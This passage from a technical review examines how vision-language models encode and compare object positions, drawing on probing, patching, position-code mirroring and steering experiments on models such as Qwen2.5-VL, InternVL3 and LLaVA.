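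The proof starts with the objects. An image of a mug and a plate should be close to the vectors for "mug" and "plate" and far from those for everything else. The best place for it is along the sum of the two. Rearranging the objects should change the vector only a little, so the layout has to fit in a small addition:

image vector = (1 − δ) × vector for the mug and plate + layout part

Here δ is a small number. Now consider three captions: "the mug is in the left half" (a), "the plate is in the left half" (b) and "the mug is left of the plate" (c). All three are true of photograph 1. Photograph 2 has both objects in the left half, but with the plate on the left of the mug. Photograph 3 has both in the right half, with the mug on the left of the plate. If each layout part moves towards true captions and away from false ones, the three are proportional to:

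- photograph 1: a + b + c
- photograph 2: a + b − c
- photograph 3: −a − b + c

Photograph 1 shares its locations with photograph 2 and its relation with photograph 3, so its layout part should be similar to both. But if the caption vectors are perpendicular, the product of layout parts 1 and 2 is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the product of layout parts 1 and 3 is −1 − 1 + 1 = −1. Whenever one product is positive, the other is negative.

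This contradiction depends on the strong assumption that a false caption repels an image exactly as much as a true one attracts it. If it repels with only k times the strength, the products become 2 − k and 1 − 2k, which are both positive when k is less than one half. The captions also share words, so their vectors are unlikely to be perpendicular. The argument shows a tension between representing locations and relations in one vector, but it doesn't show that such a vector can't distinguish left from right. The small synthetic models also use cosine similarity, and they distinguish left from right.

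The proof also implies that if an image vector is just a sum, a red cube with a blue sphere should have the same vector as a blue cube with a red sphere. Colour probes reach 96% accuracy on image vectors, which shows that real CLIP vectors are not simple sums.

Kang, Song and colleagues also tried to avoid the single vector. They compared every text token with every image patch and trained a small network on synthetic data to score the grid of similarities. On the What'sUp photographs, where guessing gives 25%, this raised accuracy from 30.5% for the underlying CLIP model to 62.6%. Training CLIP further on the same synthetic data gave 25.5%, and a learned scorer that received only the two summary vectors gave 25.4%. These comparisons suggest that the patches and tokens hold useful information that is hard to recover from the summary vectors, although longer training or more data might change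 the result.

Much of the gain came from replacing CLIP's similarities for relation words, such as "left of" and "above", with fixed random codes. The researchers gave "behind" and "above" the same code, and "in front of" and "below" another. Accuracy was only 48.6% with CLIP's own similarities for these words. CLIP's token for "left of" may identify the phrase almost perfectly, but a random code was more useful for matching the phrase to a layout.

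## Where the model gets object positions from the image

The vision encoder gives each image patch a position code, and the language backbone then assigns its own position numbers to the visual tokens. A model could get left-right information from either source. In Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, nearly all of this information seems to come from the encoder's code.

### How the encoder and the backbone mark position

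InternVL3's encoder uses learned position embeddings. It stores one vector for each cell of a 32 by 32 grid and adds it to the patch before the first layer:

patch vector = content + vector for that cell

Qwen2.5-VL uses two-dimensional rotary position embedding (2D-RoPE), which adds nothing to the patch and acts inside attention instead. To decide how much patch A takes in from patch B, an attention head compares a query vector from A with a key vector from B. 2D-RoPE first rotates both vectors by angles proportional to each patch's row and column. Take one pair of numbers from each vector, with an angle φ between query and key and a rotation of θ per column. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the score is:

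score = cos(φ + (column of B − column of A) × θ)

Only the offset between the patches matters. If φ is 30 degrees and θ is 10 degrees, a patch three columns to the right scores cos 60°, or 0.5, while one three columns to the left scores cos 0°, or 1. This head would attend more to the left. Real encoders use many such pairs, some for rows and some for columns. Qwen3-VL combines 2D-RoPE with learned embeddings.

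The visual tokens then enter the backbone as a sequence, usually row by row. InternVL3 numbers them consecutively, so in a 16 by 16 grid of tokens, horizontal neighbours are 1 apart and vertical neighbours are 16 apart. Qwen2.5-VL gives each token separate numbers for time, row and column. Apart from the numbering, the order matters because a token can use information only from earlier tokens. For example, a token at the bottom right can use information from one at the top left, but not the reverse.

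### Position information in strips

Cui, Prakash and colleagues looked for object positions in the visual tokens of five models: Qwen2-VL-2B, Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Pixtral-12B. Their simplest images show three coloured squares, evenly spaced in a row or column. The models had to complete sentences such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". Other images show coloured shapes, everyday objects, or two What'sUp photographs merged around a shared chair or table.

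The researchers trained linear probes on 90 images to classify each object's visual tokens by the object's place in the row or column. They used the connector's output vectors, before the backbone had processed them. The probes were almost always right on 30 new images. The researchers then applied them to the background, which they had not used in training. For squares in a row, the probes also classified blank patches above and below the left square as "left", so the predictions formed vertical strips.

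The squares were always in the same places, so a strip might show only that each patch encodes its own column. This must be the explanation at the start of Gemma-3-4B's encoder, where a probe already finds strips before any patch has received information from another. The model's learned embeddings mark each patch's position before the first layer. Qwen2-VL-7B relies on 2D-RoPE instead, and a probe at the same stage scored 29%, about chance. Its strips formed over the next five to ten layers.

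To test whether the encoder also represents the order of the objects, the researchers made two layouts that share one location. The last square in one row is in the same place as the first square in the other, so a probe that relied on the column alone would confuse them. A probe trained on both layouts was over 99% accurate by layer 10 in both models, so the encoder must have combined information from different parts of the image. But when the researchers trained a probe on one layout and tested it on the other, accuracy at layer 10 was 2% for Gemma and 49% for Qwen. The vectors seem to contain both an object's location in the image and its place among the other objects.

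### Swapping squares and swapping strips

Suppose one image shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and a second image swaps red and blue. The researchers copied vectors from the second run into the first. They put the red square's vectors, computed when it was on the right, into the left-hand places in the token sequence, and the blue square's vectors, computed when it was on the left, into the right-hand places. If the backbone relies on places in the sequence, it will still answer that the square to the left of green is red. If it relies on position information inside the vectors, it will answer blue.

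Copying only the tokens of the squares did not reliably change Qwen2-VL-7B's answer. Copying whole strips switched the answer to blue, both before the backbone's first layer and at every later layer up to about layer 23.

The squares' own tokens do contain position information, because the probes could decode it from them. But each square covers only four tokens in this model, and the background around it still indicated the original side. The strips are much larger, each four of the image's twelve columns wide, so swapping two of them replaces most of the image. Even so, general disruption probably doesn't explain the result, because the answer changed to the predicted colour.

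Swapping strips changed answers in all five models, but at different layers. In Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping them in the vectors that enter the backbone had no effect, but swapping them from layer 1 onwards changed answers, probably because this model keeps adding encoder features to the first few layers. In Pixtral-12B, swapping changed answers only at layers 8 to 17, which suggests that the backbone has to compute the order itself. This may explain why Pixtral did so poorly on the squares. Gemma-3-4B was an exception for vertical arrangements, where swapping strips before the backbone did not change the answer. This kind of position information also matters in ordinary photographs, since amplifying it corrected many wrong answers on COCO-spatial.

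### What the backbone can rebuild

Cui, Prakash and colleagues removed information about the order of the objects from the visual tokens, to see what the backbone does when the encoder doesn't supply it. They replaced each square's vectors with those of a square of the same colour alone in the centre of an image, and the background vectors with those from an empty image.

| Model | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
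|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% → 60% | 100% → 62% | 100% → 43% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% → 62% | 100% → 51% | 96% → 19% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% → 57% | 99% → 64% | 99% → 54% |
| Pixtral-12B | 55% → 41% | 55% → 78% | 63% → 42% |

The researchers compare these scores with 33%, the result of choosing one of three objects at random. However, the question already names the middle object, so a model that guesses between the other two would score 50%. Most of the scores after the removal are only slightly above 50%, and some are below it. Pixtral's accuracy on shapes went up, which fits the idea that it makes little use of the encoder's signal.

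Patching gives better evidence that the backbone rebuilds some of the order. After the removal, swapping only the squares' tokens did change Qwen2-VL-7B's answers, but only at layers 11 to 20. Before that, the tokens held no order to transfer. In the middle layers, the backbone had apparently added each square's place in the row to that square's own tokens. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the corresponding layers were 12 to 23. The tests could use only cases that the impaired model still answered correctly, so some involved few images.

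The completeness of the removal depends on the position code. With 2D-RoPE alone, as in Qwen2-VL, all patches of a uniform image start out identical. Attention then averages identical vectors, so the patches stay identical and contain no position information. With learned embeddings, as in Gemma, even a blank patch's vector encodes its column. Gemma's backbone could have located each square from the background vectors around it, without using its own numbering.

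### From the visual tokens to the answer

The position also has to reach the last token. In the last-token patching experiment on Qwen2-VL-7B, that token held a position at layers 20 to 22 and the answer from layer 23. Swapping strips stops working at about the same point, as expected if the last token already has the necessary information. The other four models went through the same stages, with the change at layers 18 to 21 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-2B and 22 to 25 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B. These questions all ask for a colour, a shape or an object, and a model may use different steps when it has to answer "left" or "right". Kang and colleagues, for instance, found location information at the words that name the objects.

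### Mirroring the position codes

Copying a strip replaces everything in its vectors, including what the patches look like. The mirroring experiments by Cui, Yang and colleagues change only the position code. For left-right questions, they mirrored the column number that the encoder assigns to each patch:

new column = number of columns − 1 − old column

If we reverse the column codes in a grid with columns 0 to 15, a mug in column 4 and a plate in column 11 swap codes. If these codes determine how the model tells left from right, it should answer as if someone had flipped the photograph horizontally.

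With mirrored codes, the models usually answered as if the photograph had been flipped. On 383 left-right questions from CV-Bench, these answers matched the answers to an actual flipped photograph 84 to 93% of the time in four models. The original answers matched the flipped-photograph answers 6 to 20% of the time in three of the models and 46% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which tends to say "left" whatever the image shows.

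The researchers made two similar changes in the backbone. In one, they mirrored the tokens' position numbers but left the tokens in place. In the other, they reversed the order of the tokens within each row, but each token kept its position number. The table gives the share of left-right answers that changed.

| Model | Encoder's column codes mirrored | Backbone's position numbers mirrored | Token order mirrored |
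|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 83.3% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93.9% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| InternVL3-2B | 88.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly for both the original and the flipped photograph, except the token-order figures for Qwen2.5-VL, which cover all questions.

The low figures for the backbone's position numbers mean little in Qwen2.5-VL. This model represents columns with its slowest rotations, so mirroring the column numbers changes no angle by more than 0.0062 radians in an image 36 tokens wide. InternVL3-2B is a better test because the same change alters its angles by 0.32 radians on average, and its answers still hardly changed.

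The backbone can use token order when the encoder's code is not enough. The researchers split each photograph into two tiles and had InternVL3-2B encode them separately, so the encoder's code gave positions only within each tile. Left-right accuracy fell from 73.1% to 66.7%, and swapping the order of the tiles lowered it further, to 63.0%. The second drop is small, so the model seems to use the order only weakly.

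### Direction or disruption?

Because there were only two possible answers, any damage to the position code could switch a model's answer from "left" to "right". Cui, Yang and colleagues therefore also shuffled the column codes at random. The rate of changed answers was 19 to 31 percentage points higher for shuffles that reversed the order of the two objects than for shuffles that kept it. But shuffles that kept the order still changed 17 to 44% of answers, so damage to the code accounts for part of the effect.

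Shifting all the encoder's codes sideways by half the width of the image, with codes that ran off one edge wrapping around to the other, changed 78 to 84% of answers. This shift reverses the order of two objects in opposite halves of the image and keeps the order of two objects in the same half. In InternVL3-2B, it changed more answers when it kept the order (97%) than when it reversed it (83%), possibly because it always moves the target to the other half of the image. A model that ignores the reference object and answers from the target's half would change its answer in both cases. The experiment therefore shows that the encoder's code affects the answer, but not that the model compares the two objects.

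Results from another task make it less likely that disruption explains the whole effect. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to draw a box around an object described with "left" or "right". With mirrored codes, its box overlapped well with the one it drew for the flipped photograph in 57% of 131 cases, compared with 4% with the original codes. Damaged codes would rarely produce a matching box by chance. But mirroring did cause some damage, lowering the two Qwen2.5-VL models' accuracy on counting questions by 16 and 18 points and leaving them unable to read single printed words. About a third of their attempts to read a word began with its last letters in reverse order.

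Answers about above and below depend less clearly on the code. Mirroring the row codes changed about half of the up-down answers in the Qwen models and 70% in InternVL3-2B. Reversing the order of the rows in the backbone changed 17 to 19% of the answers in Qwen2.5-VL, but other rearrangements of the rows also changed many answers, so disruption may again be the cause. The pixels can also help. For example, if a cup is on a table, the patches themselves show the contact between them.

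### Which layers of the encoder matter

Qwen2.5-VL's encoder has 32 layers. In the four global layers, each patch can attend to the whole image, and in the 28 windowed layers, only to patches in the same window. Mirroring the column codes in only the global layers changed 95.4% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers, the same share as mirroring them in every layer. Mirroring them in all the windowed layers changed only 6.7%. Mirroring them in the last layer alone, which is global, changed 72.5%. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, mirroring them in the last layer alone had the same effect as mirroring them in every layer.

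This result is compatible with the probes on Qwen2-VL-7B, which could decode positions from the encoder by layer 10. The two experiments used different models and answer different questions. A probe shows where position first becomes readable, but 2D-RoPE acts again in every layer, so a later layer can change what the earlier ones built up. In Qwen2.5-VL, mirroring every layer except the last had only 28 to 39% of the full effect.

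Cui, Yang and colleagues also removed the column codes. In the two Qwen2.5-VL models and InternVL3-2B, left-right accuracy fell to between 48 and 50%, which is chance, while up-down accuracy changed by less than 6 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B each still followed the image on about 45 questions. Mirroring both the order and the numbering of the visual tokens in the backbone changed about 30% of these answers. This is compatible with the weak backup that Cui, Prakash and colleagues found. Both teams agree that the encoder supplies most of the information about left and right.

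### When the backbone's positions do matter

Other results suggest that the backbone's positions matter more. Cui, Yang and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which randomly shuffling LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens barely affected accuracy on CV-Bench but sharply reduced it on a synthetic test where the objects' identities gave no clues. A model's dependence on token order may therefore go undetected on a standard benchmark. Unlike mirroring, random shuffling separates neighbouring patches, which may explain why these results differ from the mirroring results. The difference may also come from the model or the task.

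One explanation for weak use of the backbone's positions is that visual tokens have much longer vectors than text tokens. Many backbones rescale a copy of each hidden state before attention, so length alone does not raise a token's attention score. But they add the layer's output to the unscaled state, and the same output turns a longer state less. If the layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 1, a state of length 100 turns by only 0.6 degrees, while a state of length 1 turns by 45 degrees. *The Unseen Bias* calls this slow change "representational inertia" and reports it in a range of widely used models. Adding a normalisation layer after LLaVA-1.5's connector improved its results on many benchmarks.

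This kind of inertia would help visual tokens keep the position information they got from the encoder and limit what the backbone could add. It could explain why the encoder is the main source of object positions, but Cui, Yang and colleagues did not measure vector lengths in their models.

The backbone's numbering can also affect how well a model finds an object, even if it doesn't determine whether the model places the object on the left or the right. *From Bias to Balance* (2025) reports that models often answer inconsistently when the same visual information appears in different parts of an image, and attributes this to position embeddings in the language model, not to the vision encoder. *Circle-RoPE* argues that placing patches and words in a single sequence can make some parts of the image artificially close to a word. *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language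 Models* (2026) finds that encoding the positions of patches relative to one another helps a model locate fine details, while position effects between words and patches add little and can reduce performance.

### Would a different encoder help?

Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*, attribute this blindspot both to the training of CLIP-style encoders and to flattening an image into a sequence of patches, which they say discards its two-dimensional structure. The probing results suggest that flattening does less harm than they claim, because the vectors still contain each patch's position afterward.

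Alam and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B with four image encoders, each with and without 2D-RoPE. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match whole images with captions. SigLIP2 adds training on local detail, and AIMv2 learns to generate image patches as well as text. The table shows accuracy on VSR, in which the model judges whether a caption about spatial relations is true, and on the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench, which includes counting. For each benchmark, accuracy without 2D-RoPE comes first.

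| Encoder | VSR | CV-Bench 2D |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.8% → 57.2% | 49.0% → 44.3% |
| SigLIP | 54.9% → 57.7% | 41.2% → 42.5% |
| SigLIP2 | 52.7% → 56.5% | 44.2% → 41.5% |
| AIMv2 | 56.2% → 60.3% | 46.6% → 43.2% |

2D-RoPE improved VSR scores with every encoder but lowered CV-Bench scores with three of the four. Even the best VSR score was not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and no replacement encoder beat the original CLIP version on CV-Bench. The largest gain was in counting, where AIMv2 raised accuracy on one benchmark from 46.8% to 73.9%. In *Spatial Reasoning Is Not a Free Lunch* (2026), the same team argues that poor spatial reasoning is not just a data problem. Their results suggest that the choice of encoder matters but don't show that adding 2D-RoPE reliably helps.

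These mixed results are consistent with the mirroring experiments, because a model can depend heavily on its position code without benefiting from a second one, especially if the encoder already has learned embeddings. Position information also isn't enough if the encoder hasn't preserved what each patch contains. In *Locality Alignment Improves Vision-Language Models*, Covert, Sun and colleagues suspect that encoders trained only on whole-image labels or captions have this problem.

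Better spatial answers don't always require a better encoder. Cui, Yang and colleagues examined SpatialLadder, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with extra spatial training. The model kept all of its improvement on CV-Bench's spatial questions when they replaced its encoder with the original one. When they instead paired SpatialLadder's encoder with the original backbone, accuracy was 4.1 points lower than in the original model. Part of that drop may come from combining components that weren't trained together, but in this model at least, the gain came from the backbone making better use of what the original encoder already provided.

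## Locations attached to object words, and who is compared with whom

The vision encoder supplies the positions of objects, but its output is the same whichever object the question asks about. To answer "Is the mug to the left or right of the plate?", the language backbone has to connect the words "mug" and "plate" to places in the image and then compare those places. Kang and colleagues found that in the middle layers of 11 VLMs with up to 14 billion parameters, the hidden states at the words "mug" and "plate" contain the objects' locations, and that changing the locations in those states often changes the answer.

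### Mirror swapping

Kang and colleagues asked a model the same question twice, once with a COCO-spatial photograph and once with its mirror image. They then patched hidden states from the mirrored run into the original run, in separate tests for all the visual tokens, all the text tokens, and only the words that name the objects. When the model split a name into several tokens, such as "therm" and "ometer", they used the last one.

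They measured the effect as a fraction of the change that comes from mirroring the whole image:

shift = (P with the original image − P after the swap) ÷ (P with the original image − P with the mirrored image)

P measures how likely the model is to give the answer that is correct for the original photograph. If P is 0.9 with the original image, 0.1 with the mirrored one and 0.3 after the swap, the shift is (0.9 − 0.3) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75. A shift of 0 means the swap had no effect, and a shift of 1 means the model answers as if it had received the mirrored image.

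Swapping the visual tokens had a strong effect in early layers that faded with depth. Swapping the text tokens showed the opposite pattern. Swapping just the object words had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers. Before this band, the location information has presumably not reached those words, and after it, later tokens have already received that information.

As a control, the researchers recoloured the image instead of mirroring it. The results were mostly noise, with shifts as large as 20 in either direction. Recolouring a photograph hardly changes a left-right answer, so the denominator of the fraction is close to zero and tiny fluctuations produce huge shifts. This makes the control less informative than a second comparison, in which swapping the object words and their immediate neighbours had a much larger effect than swapping the same number of randomly chosen other words.

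Colour words may also carry locations. In another test, two objects swapped colours but stayed in the same places, and the question was about an object's colour. In the published example, swapping the object's name had no effect, while swapping the colour words changed the answer in the middle layers. Across 100 such images, the colour words mattered much more than other words. Kang and colleagues suggest that each colour word carries the location of that colour, and that the model matches this to the object's location. This result is weaker evidence about location, because it would look the same if the colour word carried the identity of the coloured object.

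### Separating an object's location from its name

The hidden state at "mug" contains both the word's meaning and the mug's location. To separate the two, Kang and colleagues made images of two objects on a 4 by 4 grid over random backgrounds. They used 90 pairs of objects, four sizes and every possible arrangement, which gave 86,400 images.

For each object, they averaged the hidden state at its name over all 16 positions and subtracted this average from the state for each position:

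location part = state at "mug" with the mug in one position − average state at "mug" over all positions

Anything that stays the same wherever the mug is, such as the meaning of the word, cancels out. They then averaged over objects to get one vector for each position, the spatial ID:

spatial ID = average location part over all objects in that position

Suppose there were only two positions and each hidden state had two numbers. If the state at "mug" is (5, 1) with the mug on the left and (7, 1) with it on the right, the average is (6, 1), and subtracting it leaves location parts of (−1, 0) and (1, 0). If the same calculation for "plate" gives (−0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0), averaging across the two objects gives spatial IDs of (−0.9, 0) for left and (0.9, 0) for right.

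To find the horizontal direction, the researchers took every pair of positions in the same row, subtracted the ID of the left position from the ID of the right one, and averaged the 24 differences. They found the vertical direction the same way, using pairs in the same column. When they plotted the 16 IDs along these two directions, the IDs formed an approximate grid in the middle layers, and the hidden state for the word "left" was closer to the IDs for the left side. In some models, the two directions were highly correlated, so those models may partly confuse horizontal and vertical positions.

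Kang and colleagues also asked a question that wasn't about space, "Is there an x or y in the image?", with the names of the objects in place of x and y. The resulting location parts clustered by position in much the same way. The models they tested therefore seem to attach a location to an object's name even when the answer doesn't depend on it, which makes spatial IDs quite different from a feature that is active only when the question is about space.

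The researchers offer a simple explanation of where the IDs come from. At the word "mug", attention finds the patch that shows the mug and copies its vector, which includes the patch's position code. The mug looks the same in every position, so subtracting the average leaves only the position code, transformed by the model's weights:

spatial ID ≈ fixed matrix × (position code of the patch − average position code)

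They tested this by fitting such a matrix for three models. With three independent dimensions, the matrix explained 85% of the variation in the IDs for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 87% for Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and 90% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With two, it explained only 46 to 61%. They measured the fit on the same positions they used to find the matrix, so the results show that the explanation is possible but don't establish that the models work this way.

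Training the vision encoder can also help the language backbone attach better locations to object words. Kang and colleagues trained only some layers of Qwen2-VL-2B's vision encoder on synthetic scenes, with an extra penalty when the location part at an object word pointed away from the correct spatial ID. After 3,200 steps, accuracy on COCO-spatial rose from 77% to 91%, compared with 85% when they trained without the penalty.

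### Moving an object by changing its name's hidden state

If the model uses spatial IDs, adding the ID for a new position to the state at "mug" should change its answers as if the mug had moved. Kang and colleagues also subtracted the ID for the mirrored position:

new state = old state + ID of the new position − ID of the mirrored position

They first tried this at the target's name in questions about 100 COCO images. IDs from further right made "right" more likely and "left" less likely, whichever answer was correct for the original image. In questions about distance, moving the target's ID to the right made "far" more likely when the other object was on the left, and "near" more likely when that object was on the right. This suggests that the model compares the target's new location with the other object's location, at least for distance.

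They then steered all 11 models towards the wrong answer on COCO-spatial. This reversed the median model's preference in about 64% of cases, compared with 29.5% for noise.

The steering was very strong, which helps explain why noise changes a surprisingly high share of answers, nearly three in ten. The researchers scaled each ID to five times the length of the hidden state they added it to. They expected subtracting the mirrored ID to bring the length back down, but this works only if the two IDs are similar. IDs for the left and right sides should differ mainly by pointing in opposite horizontal directions, so subtracting one from the other makes the result longer. If they were exactly opposite, the added vector would be ten times as long as the original state and could turn it by about 84 degrees, leaving very little of the original state.

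A change this large can flip answers just by removing information. If steering erased all the model's information from the image, about half of its correct answers would flip on a balanced two-choice test, whether it then guessed or always gave the same answer. The 64% is not much higher than that. The researchers also chose the three layers where the IDs had the strongest effect and measured the noise at those same layers, which favours the IDs in the comparison.

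The direction of the changes is better evidence than the number of flips. "Right" became steadily more likely as the ID moved to the right, which would not happen if the intervention were only erasing information. In LLaVA, horizontal steering also had no effect on the model's preference between "above" and "below", and vertical steering had no effect on its preference between "left" and "right". General disruption would probably have affected both preferences.

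Kang and colleagues also tested whether locations are specific to object words. They also extracted IDs from the words "left" and "right" in the question, and added each kind of ID in both places. The table gives the share of answers that changed.

| Model | Object-word IDs added to object words | Object-word IDs added to "left" and "right" | IDs from "left" and "right" added to object words | IDs from "left" and "right" added to those words |
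|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3B | 81% | 48% | 51% | 19% |
| Qwen, 7B | 72% | 48% | 39% | 6% |
| LLaVA, 7B | 46% | 26% | 31% | 30% |
| LLaVA, 13B | 48% | 15% | 19% | 8% |

Object-word IDs worked best at object words in all four models. But adding them to "left" and "right" also changed nearly half of the Qwen models' answers, so later layers can use location information from other words in the question. In the LLaVA models, even the best combination changed no more answers than complete erasure could.

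### From the scene to the question to the answer

Song and colleagues traced locations from the scene to the answer in LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B, mainly using their scenes with three shapes in a row or column. They also gave written descriptions of the scenes to the VLM and to the original language model it was built from. The original model's results show what the backbone could do before it learned to process images.

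They started with pairs of inputs that the model answered correctly, then copied hidden states from one run into the other, one layer at a time. They counted how often this restored the preference for the answer from the first run.

When the two objects had swapped locations in the image, copying the visual tokens restored the answer in early and middle layers, almost completely at the best layers. Copying the two object names in the question worked in middle layers, and copying the last token worked in late layers. When the objects had instead swapped roles in the question, copying the visual tokens had almost no effect, as expected, because those tokens are identical in both runs. Copying the object names again worked, as did copying the last token in late layers.

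The sequence was similar when scenes were described in text, with the object names taking the place of the visual tokens. Copying these names restored up to about 95% of answers in the VLMs and 73% in the original language models.

These results show where a change affects the answer, but not that location information moves from the scene to the question. To test that, Song and colleagues extracted location IDs, which are much like spatial IDs, from the scene tokens and from the object names in the question. They subtracted the average state for each kind of object, such as a red circle, and then averaged what remained for each location. The difference between the "right" and "left" IDs gave a horizontal axis. At the object names, they calculated:

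comparison score = (location part at the target − location part at the reference) · axis

The sign of this score predicted the relation well on new scenes, while perpendicular axes did little better than chance. The researchers then copied scene tokens from a run with the objects' locations swapped and measured the score at the question's object names in later layers. The score moved towards the swapped layout and many answers flipped, so the scene tokens affect both the locations encoded at those names and the answers.

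Finally, they changed the question words directly. The target's name received the reference's location and the reference's name received the target's:

new state at "mug" = old state + strength × (ID of the plate's location − ID of the mug's location)

The table gives the share of answers that flipped at the best layer.

| Model | Scene as an image | Scene as text | Scene as text, original language model |
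|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 75.0% | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 93.8% | 87.0% | 65.1% |
| Pixtral-12B | 87.5% | 82.3% | 46.4% |

Most of the flips occurred in middle layers. Random directions of the same length, IDs with shuffled labels and perpendicular directions all had much weaker effects. The shuffled IDs are an especially useful control because they come from the same hidden states as the real ones. They give stronger evidence than the noise comparison that location information is present at object names, though only for simple scenes with templated questions. The percentages are higher than they would be at a typical layer because they come from the best layer.

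The text results suggest that language models already attach locations to names before they learn to process images. Training on images may then teach them to get those locations from visual tokens. The effect was larger in the VLMs than in the original language models, even when both received text, so multimodal training may also strengthen the mechanism.

### Target minus reference

The relation depends on the target's location minus the reference's, so the model must also encode which object is the target. Suppose the mug is at −1 on the horizontal axis and the plate is at +1. With the mug as the target, the result is −1 − (+1) = −2, which means "left". Reversing the roles gives +1 − (−1) = +2, which means "right".

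The same calculation can be written with a role for each object, +1 for the target and −1 for the reference:

answer = (mug's role × mug's location) + (plate's role × plate's location)

For the original question, this is (+1 × −1) + (−1 × +1) = −2. Reversing the roles gives (−1 × −1) + (+1 × +1) = +2. The model has to multiply role and location, or do something equivalent, because adding the two locations gives zero for both questions. Attention could do this if one head attended to the target and copied its location while another attended to the reference and copied its location with the opposite sign. Song and colleagues did not trace the calculation to particular heads, so this is only one way it might work.

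They did find a direction that seems to represent the roles. To estimate it, they took the hidden state at an object's name when the object was the target and subtracted the state at the same name when it was the reference. The scene stays the same, so the object's location should cancel out. The order of mention does not, so they repeated the subtraction with their reference-first questions ("Relative to the plate, is the mug on the left or right?"):

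- first template: difference = effect of role + effect of being mentioned first
- second template: difference = effect of role − effect of being mentioned first

Averaging the two leaves the effect of role, provided order has the same effect in both templates. The researchers then averaged over many objects to get the role direction. Differences for new objects mostly pointed the same way.

It may still represent grammar as well as role. In both templates, the target is the subject of the question, and the reference follows a preposition. A model could use grammar to identify the target, but only in questions with this structure. The question "Does the plate have the mug on its left or its right?" would distinguish grammar from role, because the plate is the subject but also the reference.

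To test whether the models use the role direction, Song and colleagues subtracted it from the representation of the target's name and added it to that of the reference's name. This lowered the correct answer's score, relative to the opposite answer's, more than making the same change with random perpendicular directions of the same length. The effect was strongest in early to middle layers and grew with the strength of the change. It appeared with both templates, so order of mention is unlikely to explain it.

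At full strength, this change should swap the two objects' roles and reverse the answer, as changing the question does. The researchers report how far the correct answer's advantage fell relative to the controls, which does not establish how often the answer reversed. The result shows that the direction affects the comparison, but not that the model uses only this direction to assign roles.

Strengthening the roles had the opposite effect. The researchers added the direction to the target's name and subtracted it from the reference's, using directions, layers and strengths that they had chosen on synthetic scenes. On the table-and-chair photographs in What'sUp, this raised the share of role-reversal pairs in which both answers were correct:

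| Model | Photograph | Scene as text | Scene as text, original language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 70.6% → 73.9% | 52.2% → 54.9% | 38.6% → 43.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 96.1% → 96.6% | 78.7% → 80.9% | 46.9% → 50.3% |
| Pixtral-12B | 69.1% → 72.3% | 57.8% → 65.7% | 50.0% → 58.8% |

The gains were small with photographs, at 0.5 to 3.3 points, but reached 8.8 points with text. InternVL3.5 had little room to improve on photographs. The same settings improved role-reversal scores in all nine cases on COCO-spatial. On left-right questions from GQA, another set of everyday photographs, they improved scores in seven of the nine cases. The largest gain there was 17.8 points, for InternVL3.5's original language model.

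Most scores on location-swap pairs also rose, including a gain of 9.4 points for Pixtral with text. This is consistent with the role explanation, because a model that confuses target and reference can fail those pairs too. The effect was more specific to roles in LLaVA-1.6 with text, where the role-reversal score rose while accuracy and location-swap scores fell slightly.

The published gains are measured against the same model without steering. A comparison with random directions would help, because even those can correct some errors. Cui, Prakash and colleagues amplified random directions in the visual tokens on COCO-spatial and corrected 10% of Gemma-3-4B's errors and 13% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, choosing the best strength for each example.

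There is less evidence on whether these models subtract the reference's location from the target's. Swapping the two locations would also flip the answer of a model that used only the target's side of the image. Song and colleagues' three-object scenes make this shortcut less useful. A more direct test would change only the location attached to the reference's name. If the model subtracts, keeping the mug at −1 and moving the plate from +1 to −3 should give −1 − (−3) = +2 and change the answer from "left" to "right".

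### Visual tokens or object words?

These findings seem to conflict with Cui, Prakash and colleagues, who found that object order comes mainly from visual tokens spread over large strips of the image. In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping those strips changed the answer until about layer 23 of 28. The mirror-swapping results suggest that the visual tokens should have lost their influence by that depth.

The two accounts are partly compatible because they describe different stages of the same process. The visual tokens carry the locations in earlier layers and the object names carry them in later layers, so changing either can change the answer.

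The patching results from Song and colleagues support this. When they copied all the visual tokens from a run with swapped locations, 62.9% of LLaVA-1.6's answers flipped. That figure averages over all layers, including late ones where changing the image no longer matters. A change that flipped every answer in the first 20 of the model's 32 layers and none afterwards would average 62.5%. So the 62.9% can't be compared directly with the 75.0% from steering object names, which comes from the best layer alone.

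When the researchers copied only the visual tokens in the objects' regions and in the rows or columns through them, the average fell to 34.0%. It fell from 69.1% to 11.6% for InternVL3.5 and from 51.2% to 5.1% for Pixtral. Much of the location information must therefore lie outside the objects, as the strip experiments also showed.

Depth does not fully explain why visual tokens mattered until so late in Qwen2-VL-7B. The difference may come from the question. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) point out that Cui, Prakash and colleagues asked for the colour of a square in a given position. The model had to work out which square the question meant, then get its colour from the visual tokens. When the answer is "left" or "right", the model does not need to return to the image once it has both locations. This fits the patching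 results, in which the last token held a position just before it held a colour. But Salazar and colleagues did not test the colour question, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

In their own experiment, they ran Qwen3-VL-4B on one image and replaced the hidden states of all the question words, at every layer, with those from a run with a different image. The visual tokens then supported one answer and the question words another.

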